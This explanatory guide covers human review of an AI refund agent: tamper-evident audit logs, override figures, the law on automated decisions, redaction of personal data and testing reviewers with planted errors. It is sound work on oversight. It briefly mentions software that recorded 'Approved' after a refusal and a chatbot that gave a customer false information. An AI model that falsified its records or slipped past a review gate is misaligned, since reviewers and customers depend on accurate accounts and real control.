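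The record includes the reviewer's workload because it may later matter whether they had time to examine the case. The software can fill in every field except the reviewer's reason and the added evidence, so the record should add little time to a three-minute review. A short menu of reasons with room for a note would make the entries easier to count, provided reviewers don't just choose the first option.

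The record contains personal data about the customer and the reviewer, so the retailer has to limit who can read it and how long it keeps it (see "Limiting the personal data reviewers see").

### Protecting the record from later changes

An employee who approved a bad payment, or a company facing a lawsuit, may want to change the record. Software can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before it:

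fingerprint of record *n* = hash(record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1).

Suppose someone changes $120 to $200 in the fifth record. The record's fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the sixth, so anyone who checks the chain will notice. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the retailer could send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening, because a rewritten chain would not match the auditor's copy.

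*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends having the agent sign each action with a private key and storing the signed records in a Merkle tree. The tree repeatedly combines the records' fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. To check one record out of 1,000, an auditor needs about ten other fingerprints instead of the other 999 records.

The tree makes changes to past logs detectable, but only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the final fingerprint. The survey overstates this as a guarantee that nobody can alter past logs. If software writes "Approved" after a refusal, as one of the n8n workflows did, the tree also preserves that false entry. Similarly, a signature shows which key signed a record but not who was using the key.

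A second record kept by someone else can expose entries that were false from the start. The retailer's payment provider keeps its own list of refunds, and each night the retailer could match these to approvals for the same amounts. If a refund has no approval, something bypassed the gate. A customer may still be waiting for any approved refund that is missing from the provider's list. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) raises the question of who else could keep an independent record of an agent's actions, and what privacy duties that would create. Refunds are an easy case because the provider already has the data. For an agent that edits internal documents, there may be no natural second record.

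### Reconstructing and explaining a decision

Suppose the jacket customer complains in March that the retailer owed them $200. By then the refund rules have changed, the courier has deleted its page and employee 27 has left. The saved evidence still shows that the customer had paid $200 and already received $80. Without it, the retailer would have to assume that the current data and rules match those at the time of the decision, which Knight says companies can rarely prove.

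The retailer can use the same record to explain the decision to the customer as soon as it is made. Its message could read: "We have refunded $120 for the jacket, which the courier lost. You paid $200 for this order and received $80 on Monday for the shoes. Our automated system proposed a different amount, and an employee corrected it. If you disagree, reply with reference 4127 and a different employee will decide."

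According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person who wants to challenge an agent's action needs to know whether they may challenge it, how to identify it, who will review the challenge and what remedy could follow. A message that says only "a team member reviewed your request" gives them none of this information.

An explanation that includes too much can help fraudsters. The retailer can avoid this by separating the reason for the review from the reason for the decision. The customer needs to know that the order total was $200, not which signals raised the risk score. This is harder when the score was itself the reason for a refusal, as in a case the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had led a phone company to turn down a customer. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how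 personal data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority has to weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

### Finding rules that cause many overrides

Knight recommends treating repeated overrides of the same kind as a sign that a rule, data source, model or workflow needs to change. The retailer's records for 20 working days might look like this. The total is what we would expect if reviewers caught 80% of wrong proposals and refused 5% of correct ones.

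| Type of refund | Reviewed | Overridden | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order with an earlier refund | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| Missing parcel, courier recorded delivery | 600 | 228 | 38% |
| Missing parcel, no courier record | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Damaged item | 1,300 | 78 | 6% |
| Other | 1,000 | 23 | 2% |
| All | 4,000 | 515 | 13% |

The first two rows need different remedies, which the retailer can identify from the reviewers' reasons. If reviewers made the same subtraction in 90 of the 96 overrides on orders with an earlier refund, the retailer should have software do it. If the reasons in the second row contradict one another, the retailer still has to settle its rule for disputed deliveries.

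A low share is harder to interpret, because reviewers who approved damaged-item claims without looking at the photographs would also produce one.

### Publishing override figures

A company can also publish how often its reviewers override the agent. Regulators in other fields require similar disclosures. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms report how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many of those decisions they reverse. In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers had to start publishing in 2026 what share of requests for advance approval they deny and what share they approve after an appeal.

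Such figures can be misleading. If every override in the table above were a refusal, reviewers would have correctly refused 336 refunds and wrongly refused 179. If a quarter of the wrongly refused customers appealed and won, while a tenth of the correctly refused customers appealed and lost, the retailer would report about 79 appeals, 57% of them successful. That would overstate the share of refusals that were wrong, which is 35%, and omit the roughly 134 customers who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. It would also omit the 84 wrong refunds that reviewers approved, because customers who receive too much money don't appeal.

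The retailer should therefore publish the number of cases behind each percentage and say that appeals cover only one kind of error. Publishing an override rate alone could do harm, because a manager can make the figure look better by telling reviewers to refuse more or fewer proposals.

### Approval without examination

An audit trail can prove that someone approved an action, but not that they examined it. A very short review time can expose a careless approval, since nobody can read an order history in two seconds, but a long one doesn't show that the reviewer was reading, because they may have left the request open while doing something else. Recording which links the reviewer opened helps a little, although reviewers who know about this may open links without reading them. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires cases with known answers (see "Testing the gate and deciding whether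 to keep it").

The best-known case of very rapid approval is that of the US health insurer Cigna, which Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's software, PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, it prepared a denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the retailer's 200 flagged refunds a day would take four minutes.

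Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine care and did not deny anyone treatment, because it took place after treatment. Patients in California sued the company in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. PxDx was simple matching software rather than an AI agent, but an agent can fill a queue just as quickly. The doctors' signatures did not protect Cigna from the dispute, and the records of how fast they signed became evidence against it.

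Even so, some companies keep a gate mainly for accountability. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the software company MongoDB, argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. That is reasonable for a large bank transfer, where someone should be able to explain the decision even if the agent is almost always right. But accountability doesn't justify a gate where the reviewer has no time to form a view, because that reviewer can't explain the decision.

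### Legal duties

Several laws and official guidelines now require more than a recorded approval.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Allow them only in certain cases, usually with a right to human review | In force since May 2018 |
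| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Keep logs and assign capable people to oversee the system | December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers' denials on grounds of medical necessity | Have a medical director review each denial individually | In force since July 2026 |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Assign responsibility for AI and apply controls such as human oversight | In phases from October 7, 2027 and October 7, 2028 |

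Most refunds probably fall outside all four, because losing $200 seldom affects someone as much as losing a loan or medical cover. A company that uses the same kind of gate for loans, hiring or insurance claims has to account for them.

Under the GDPR, a decision's lawfulness can depend on whether a person truly took part in it. A token gesture doesn't count, according to 2018 guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, so a company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every loan rejection. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

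The EU Court of Justice extended this reasoning in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judgment concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply to an agent and a reviewer in one company. If reviewers nearly always follow the agent, a court might treat the agent's proposal as the real decision. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this. Recorded reasons and added evidence would help the company show that its reviewers decided for themselves. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so companies should check the current text.

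In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems to the dates in the table. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The content of the duties on logs and oversight stayed the same. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

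These duties leave gaps for human review. The Act sets no minimum review time per case. It requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only if the system recognises people remotely, for example by their faces. A company using a credit-scoring system could therefore keep the logs the Act requires and still be unable to say who approved a refusal or why. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough if customers can sue for several years.

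Arizona's law is more specific about the review itself. According to Knight, the medical director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. Software can still collect the records and suggest an answer, but signing a batch of denials at 1.2 seconds each would be very hard to reconcile with a duty to review them individually.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions on October 7, 2026, with expectations proportionate to the risk. Boards and senior managers must assign clear responsibility for AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions must also keep an inventory of their AI systems that lists the people accountable for them, as The Straits Times' *Financial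 institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports. The controls on testing, monitoring and human oversight come in the second phase, in 2028.

MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. It has also published SAFR, a framework that is closer to a design for a review gate. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* explains that SAFR defines how a financial institution authorises an agent's actions, when a person becomes involved and what the system records at every decision.

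### Who answers for an approved action

Suppose a reviewer had approved the full $200 for the jacket, so the customer received $280 on a $200 order. Who appears responsible for this mistake would depend on how it was recorded.

| What the audit trail shows | Who could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| The screen showed the $280 total, the queue was short and the reviewer approved after four seconds | The reviewer |
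| The screen showed the total, but 40 requests were waiting and reviewers had a target of one a minute | The manager who set the target and the staffing |
| The screen left out Monday's refund | The team that designed the screen |
| The reviewer refused, but the software paid anyway | The software's developer, or the staff who configured it |

Responsibility can also be shared. Jarmak draws on research for the principle that people should be responsible for an outcome to the extent that they have the ability and authority to control it. By that standard, the manager in the second row carries most of the responsibility. The reviewer carries some of it, because even someone with a target of one case a minute might still have noticed a total in large print.

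Legal liability to a customer is a separate matter and usually falls on the company that uses the agent. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally if an employee had approved the chatbot's message. MAS takes a similar position that financial institutions remain accountable for AI in their services, even when another company built it.

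The developer may also have to pay. New EU product-liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a simple overpayment, so the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the developer to recover the extra $80.

Deciding in advance who does which part of the record-keeping makes it easier to assign responsibility later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build the logging tools and that the companies using an agent configure those tools and protect the logs. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

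### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person near an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light led operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators. A refund reviewer who sees "Refused" on the screen while the payment goes out is in a similar position.

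One objection to review gates is that, by design, they create a person to blame. The company gains a name to put on each decision, and the reviewer becomes responsible for hundreds of actions after having a minute to consider each one. A more detailed audit trail could make this worse by proving exactly who approved each action.

How far the objection applies depends on what the reviewer can do. Jarmak sets out four conditions from research on human oversight. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, see the evidence in time, and judge freely, and must intend to do the job. A reviewer with an impossible quota fails the third condition even if the software blocks every action they refuse. Jarmak also cites Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use automated advice. Green concluded that people generally could not do what the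 policies required, and that an institution should have to show that its oversight works before relying on it.

There is little evidence on how often reviewers of AI agents take the blame. Elish's cases are accidents in aviation and nuclear power, and Jarmak describes the research on accountability for agents as thin and recent. In the Cigna case, patients sued the company, although doctors had signed the denials. Blame inside a company is harder to observe because firms rarely publish whom they disciplined and why.

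Organizations should either give reviewers real control or stop holding them responsible. At the retailer, real control would mean letting reviewers put a request on hold without missing a target, giving them the courier's records, and allowing them to stop the agent when something looks seriously wrong. Jarmak recommends testing these powers from the reviewer's own account, since an administrator's demonstration may rely on permissions the reviewer doesn't have. If the retailer can't give reviewers these powers, it should move the responsibility to whoever has control.

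The gate also needs a named owner. This person would set the cutoff for review, the number of reviewers and what reviewers see on screen. They would also check the override figures each month and be able to switch the agent off. If 40 requests were waiting, the owner would have to add reviewers or slow the agent down, and would be accountable for the result if they did neither. A compliance officer without these powers would be a poor choice, since they would be blamed for a queue they couldn't shorten.

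Naming an owner shouldn't excuse reviewers completely. If they faced no consequences for their decisions, they would have less reason to read the requests. The retailer could hold them responsible for problems they could have noticed on the screen in the time they had, which is why the record of the jacket refund includes the evidence, the times and the length of the queue.

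## Limiting the personal data reviewers see

Most of the evidence in a refund record is a customer's personal data. When a routine refund goes through a review gate, an employee reads the customer's message, address and order history, which only software would otherwise handle. The audit trail also keeps a copy.

Little privacy is usually lost when the reviewer is the agent's user. Someone who approves a coding agent's command, or an email an agent drafted for them, mostly sees files and messages they could already open. A refund reviewer, however, sees the data of a stranger or sometimes an acquaintance, which can be worse. *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface* (Kum, Ragan and colleagues, 2019) cites a Mayo Clinic survey in which many patients worried most about exposure to people they knew, such as a neighbour seeing their health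 records at work.

### Where the data goes

A single refund request can expose the customer's data in several places.

- **The case file** holds the name, address, order and payment details.
- **The agent's context** can hold much more. An agent may read a customer's whole account to answer a question about one parcel. If the screen shows everything the agent read, the reviewer might learn that last year's return was late because of a hospital stay.
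- **Screenshots** capture whatever else was on the page. Tools that redact text can't help until other software has read the text in the picture.
- **Notifications** sent by email or to a chat channel show the data to everyone who receives them, and leave a copy in a system with its own deletion rules. A case number and a link would be enough.
- **Outside companies** may supply the reviewers or the agent. Meta (2025) tells people who chat with a business through its AI that the business and Meta can both see the chat, and that Meta may use service providers.
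- **Second reviewers**, adjudicators and auditors open the same file again.
- **Stored copies** build up out of sight. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, point out that text sent to a language model also ends up with the model's provider, in application logs and in the traces that engineers use for debugging.

### How many cases reviewers open

The simplest safeguard is to review fewer cases. The table covers 250 working days and assumes an 80% catch rate.

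| What the retailer reviews | Case viewings | Wrong refunds stopped | Viewings per wrong refund stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 refunds a day | 250,000 | 6,000 | 42 |
| The riskiest 200 a day | 50,000 | 4,200 | 12 |

Reviewing the other 800 refunds a day would add 200,000 viewings and stop 1,800 more errors, or 111 viewings for each additional error stopped. Reviewing a tenth of the flagged refunds a second time would add 5,000 viewings. If two people decided every flagged refund and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements, about 26 a day, there would be about 106,500 viewings in total.

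The 50,000 is a count of viewings rather than people, because one customer may ask for several refunds and one file may name several people, such as the recipient of a gift. The agent's proposal was correct in 44,750 of these viewings. Selective review also concentrates the exposure on customers with high risk scores, so reviewers may open the same people's files repeatedly.

### Workers who saw private data

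The best-documented recent cases involve people who rated or labelled data to improve AI products. None of them involved approving an agent's actions.

In August 2025, contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, as Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Meta said it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle what they come across.

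Images can reveal more personal data. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* describes a February 2026 investigation by two Swedish newspapers. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, labelled footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train AI. They said they had seen people undressing, having sex and using the toilet, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, which affected 1,108 workers. AI Directory reports that Meta told the BBC Sama did not meet its standards, and that Sama disputed this. Users in the United States sued Meta.

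International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* summarises a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media. OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies from one to seven. The contractors didn't see usernames but did see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which sometimes included a location. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential. OpenAI said it first runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details, but acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual ones. It also pointed to a page on its website where it says that people may review content to improve its models.

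Similar complaints go back at least to 2019, when journalists revealed that contractors for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft were listening to recordings from voice assistants. Apple suspended its programme, apologised and made human review of Siri recordings optional.

A review gate can be harder to make private than chatbot rating, because a refund reviewer may need an address or a payment record to find a mistake, while a person rating a chatbot's reply rarely needs to know who the user is. The retailer should also tell customers that a person may read their request. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty lies with the company that collects the data. The retailer would therefore keep the duty even if it hired an outside review firm.

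### What automatic redaction misses

Redaction software finds personal details and hides them before a reviewer opens the case. The simplest tools search for patterns, such as the @ sign in an email address. Others use a language model to recognise names and addresses from the surrounding words. The measured accuracy of these tools varies widely with the text.

| Test | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
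| 100 invented résumés | Patterns, plus the applicant's known name | Caught 88.9% of personal details |
| 100 invented résumés | Microsoft's Presidio, with extra rules | Caught 100% |
| Large set of synthetic text | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Caught 98% |
| Personal details with no words around them | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Caught 58.4% |
| 1,067 real police narratives | Presidio | Missed at least one name in 71.3% of narratives |
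| 1,067 real police narratives | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Missed at least one name in 66.6% |
| 1,067 real police narratives | bc2, built for this task | Missed at least one name in 2.1% |

The first two results come from Yashwant and colleagues. The patterns missed the name of every applicant's reference because nobody had given the software those names in advance. They would also miss the name of a neighbour mentioned in a refund message. The fastest tool that caught everything took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, so speed is not a reason to go without one. But the résumés were short and all had the same layout.

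OpenAI (2026) tested its own Privacy Filter on synthetic text. The filter caught only 41.4% of addresses, even when a phrase such as "my home address is" came just before them. Addresses appear in almost every refund file.

The police narratives come from *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026). California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision without seeing names or mentions of race, and bc2 prepared the redacted text for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. This closely resembles a review gate, since a person makes a real decision from a redacted file. The researchers built bc2 and improved it using the same narratives they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They used a language model to find what bc2 had missed, and a sample of human judgments to correct the model's errors.

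Much of the gap between 98% and 66.6% arises because the first figure counts individual details and the second counts whole narratives, which fail if even one name is missed. If a tool has an independent 2% chance of missing each detail, a file with ten details has an 18% chance of exposing at least one, and a file with 50 has a 64% chance. At ten details per file, about 9,100 of the retailer's 50,000 viewings a year would expose at least one detail.

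Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. In the researchers' test, 3.3% of narratives still contained information that the law required to be removed. The rates may differ partly because the documents did, but readers may also overlook leaks or not bother to report them, so a retailer shouldn't rely on its reviewers' complaints to measure the failure rate.

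Using a large language model for redaction creates its own privacy risk. bc2 uses GPT-4.1, so another company's model may process the full text before the reviewer sees the redacted version. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, but it missed far more names.

Redaction can also hide too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined transcripts that a Presidio-based system had redacted. The system had missed 159 names, yet about 93% of the items it had hidden as phone numbers were not personal data. In a refund file, a similar system could easily hide an order number or amount that the reviewer has to check.

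People don't agree on what to hide either. For *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants matched the researchers' labels on 89.4% of the details that always need hiding, but on only 47.7% of those that need hiding only in some contexts. The retailer therefore has to write its own list of what a refund reviewer may see, and test the software against it on real messages.

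### Replacing names with placeholders

Blacking out every name makes a file hard to follow because the reviewer can't tell whether two hidden names belong to the same person, such as when one name ordered a jacket and the other signed for it. Yashwant and colleagues give each value its own numbered placeholder, such as "Person 1", which stays the same throughout the text. The software can put the real values back when a tool needs them.

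Their method treats "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" as two people, which could mislead a reviewer. bc2 keeps a list of the people it has already replaced and uses the same placeholder for each person across all the documents in a case. A retailer that did this across cases could show a reviewer that "Customer 1" had made four claims this month without revealing the customer's name. But a reviewer can learn more about a person the longer that person keeps the same placeholder.

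The remaining text can still reveal personal information. Walia and colleagues estimated how well a statistical model could predict whether an arrested person was non-White. They scored it by how often it ranked a non-White person's case above a White person's case from the same county, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.821 with all the information in the narrative, 0.702 without the information that California's law requires removing, and 0.627 when the locations and other physical descriptions that bc2 also removes were taken out too. At the retailer, a reviewer may be able to identify a customer as reliably from the delivery of a wheelchair ramp to a small village as from a name.

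### Revealing a field only when the reviewer needs it

Redaction may hide the evidence of an error. If it lowered the catch rate on the flagged refunds from 80% to 75%, about one more wrong refund would go out each day, costing $210 a day, or $1.05 per case. That loss could be worth accepting to keep medical details private, but the retailer can often avoid it by letting reviewers open hidden fields.

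Kum and colleagues tested limiting the data reviewers see with 120 people, mostly students, who had to decide whether two records described the same person. One group saw all the data. Another started with every field masked, apart from symbols showing where the records differed, and could click to reveal more. The researchers scored privacy risk by how much data each participant revealed and how few people had the same details. The group that could click averaged 7.85%, compared with 100% for the group that saw everything. It was not clearly slower or less accurate, but with groups of only 22 and 23 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

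Two other groups could reveal data only up to a fixed risk score, and the group with a limit of about 5% to 6% made more errors than the group with a limit of about 37%. A low limit is a problem in the few cases where someone needs to see a lot of the data. *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data* (Li, D'Souza and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier study of 104 people in which accuracy was 84.1% with full access and 74.5% with everything masked. People who saw about 30% of the data decided about as well as those who saw all of it.

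This method suits comparing two records unusually well, because the symbols already show most of what matters. Refund reviewers may need to open more fields, but the results still favour asking reviewers for a reason over capping how many fields they can open.

The data also has to be masked before it is sent to the reviewer. Rohde, Christen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure*, point out that earlier systems masked data only on the screen, while the organisation doing the review still received all of it. In the system Li and colleagues describe, the reviewer's computer receives a value only after the reviewer asks for it. This protection matters most when the retailer uses an outside review firm.

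### A refund screen that starts redacted

Suppose a customer says a $120 parcel never arrived, but the courier recorded it as delivered. The agent proposes a refund, and the reviewer first sees this.

| Field | First view |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Refund $120 to the card used for this order |
| Customer | Customer 1, no other claims in the past year |
| Message | "My parcel never arrived. Please call me on [phone number]." |
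| Courier's record | Delivered on Tuesday at 14:10 |
| Delivery address | Hidden. Does not exactly match the courier's record. |
| Card number, email address, other orders | Not available to refund reviewers |

The mismatch could be a spelling difference or a delivery to the wrong home. The reviewer clicks on the address and chooses "compare with courier's record" from a short list of reasons. The order was for Flat 12, but the courier recorded a delivery to Flat 21. The parcel went to the wrong flat, so the reviewer approves the refund.

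The software logs who opened the field, when and why, but doesn't copy the address into that log. It hides the address again when the case closes or after five minutes without activity. If this added ten seconds to every flagged refund, it would cost about $22 a day.

The screen depends on the software that compares the addresses. If that software ignored flat numbers, it would report a match, and the reviewer might turn away an honest customer. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the address even when the screen shows no problem. Otherwise the company may also struggle to show that its reviewers considered all the relevant data, as European guidelines expect for decisions with serious effects.

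Access should depend on the reviewer's role and the case. A refund reviewer could open only the cases assigned to them, so they couldn't look up a neighbour. A fraud specialist could also see earlier payments. A manager should check the access log for reviewers who open far more fields than their colleagues. If everyone opens the same hidden field in nearly every case, they need it and it shouldn't be hidden.

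The retailer can also block downloads and copying, and print the reviewer's employee number faintly across the screen to discourage photographs. Keeping unnecessary data off the screen is more reliable, because these measures don't stop someone from photographing the screen or remembering what they read.

### Deleting data while keeping a record

A complete audit trail helps a customer who disputes a refund, but it also keeps that customer's data for longer. Privacy laws limit what personal data reviewers see and how long a company keeps it. Kum and colleagues note that the US health-privacy law HIPAA generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary and the GDPR has a similar principle of data minimisation.

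The GDPR also lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose. It sets no general time limit, and the UK's data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects each organisation to justify its own retention periods. France's authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations usually keep logs of who accessed data for six months to a year. HIPAA requires health organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years but sets no retention period for medical records, though US state laws often do.

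Under the GDPR, a customer can ask a company to erase their data, but the company may keep what it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim. The exception covers only that data, so the retailer could set different retention periods for different parts of the record.

| Data | When the retailer deletes it | Why it keeps it until then |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and debugging traces | After 30 days | To investigate faults |
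| Log of revealed fields | After one year | To detect misuse |
| Evidence that decided the refund | When the customer can no longer sue | To answer a dispute |
| Counts of decisions by type of refund | No fixed date | To improve the rules, with no customer data |

Deleting an address from the audit trail would break its chain of fingerprints. The retailer can avoid this by storing the address separately. The audit record then holds only a fingerprint of the address combined with a long random number:

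stored value = hash(address, random number).

On the deletion date, the retailer deletes the address and the random number. The record doesn't change, so an auditor can still check the chain. If the fingerprint were made from the address alone, someone could calculate the fingerprints of every address in a town and find the match. Backups need the same deletion date, or they will still contain the address.

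Human review can create copies that outlast the original. According to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, Google can keep human-reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, even after the user deletes them. If a refund customer asks the retailer to erase their data, the retailer has to find the reviewers' copies as well as the original order.

A court can also suspend a deletion schedule. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) describes how a preservation order in May 2025 disrupted OpenAI's normal practice of erasing deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The order came in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, which later demanded 20 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The retailer could face a similar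 order over its refund records, so it shouldn't rely on deletion dates to protect data that reviewers never needed.

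## Testing the gate and deciding whether to keep it

Every review costs money, delays a customer and exposes personal data, so the retailer needs to know whether its reviewers catch enough errors to justify the reviews. The approval rate can't show this, because careful and careless reviewers can approve the same share of cases.

If 3% of proposals are wrong and reviewers approve 97%, the earlier equation for the approval rate holds for any catch rate *c* if the wrong-rejection rate *r* is 0.03(1 − *c*)/0.97. Each team in the table approves 970 of 1,000 refunds. The last column assumes that each review costs $2 and each wrong rejection costs $10.

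| Catch rate | Wrong-rejection rate | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds refused | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 | $4,000 |
| 80% | 0.6% | 24 | 6 | $2,740 |
| 13.6% | 2.7% | 4 | 26 | −$1,443 |

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 97% to 95%, the agent may have got worse or the reviewers may have become stricter.

A checklist of training and procedures doesn't help either, because all three teams could pass it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the alternative of having people oversee a system for a set time and measuring whether they detect wrong outputs and override them accurately.

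### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known wrong proposal that a company places in the review queue to see whether reviewers stop it. Many airports test security officers in the same way, with software that projects images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records how many the officers find. Officers found an average of 88% at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Officers there also rated 600 of the images. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to recognise these flaws may start looking for them instead of for weapons.

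Reviewers could also recognize a seeded refund as a test if, for example, the courier's website has no record of the parcel. To avoid this, the retailer could base seeded refunds on recent orders whose courier records contradict the claim, though this exposes those customers' data again. It could also reuse wrong refunds it discovered later, with the names changed. These include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it should create others by altering correct refunds.

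The catch rate depends largely on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The retailer should therefore choose its mix of planted errors before the test, based on the mistakes its agent makes, and report the catch rate for each type.

Some of the errors planted to test a gate should be deletions of information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions.

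Approving a seeded refund must never send money. The payment software should check for a marker that reviewers can't see and block the payment regardless of their decision. The retailer also has to block messages to the customer and keep seeded refunds out of its override figures and the data that trains its risk score.

It should try all this in a copy of the system first. Jarmak recommends testing the gate's software in the same kind of contained environment. The tester approves, refuses and edits requests, lets some expire, switches off each component in turn, and checks that a refused action cannot run by any route.

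The test also has to measure wrong rejections, or a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital work, measured them for an automated judge, which caught 428 of 472 planted failures but also flagged 14 of 120 unmodified cases. The retailer can get a similar figure without planting correct refunds by having a second person re-examine the real refunds that reviewers refused. At an 80% catch rate and a 5% wrong-rejection rate, that person would have about 26 refunds a day to check.

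### What to tell reviewers

The retailer should tell its reviewers that the queue contains test cases, roughly how many there are, and who sees the results. It only needs to keep secret which cases are tests. Reviewers who discover undisclosed tests may stop trusting their employer and waste time guessing which requests are real. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection authority (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

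Reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully. That would distort a one-week trial, but if the tests continue all year at the same rate, the extra care becomes part of how the gate normally works.

Too many seeds change behaviour in another way, because people notice errors more easily when errors are common. Five seeds a day for ten days would raise the share of wrong proposals among the flagged refunds from 10.5% to 12.7%. Planting all fifty in one day would raise it to 28%, and that day's catch rate would be a poor guide to the rate on ordinary days. An AI reviewer also adjusts to the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common.

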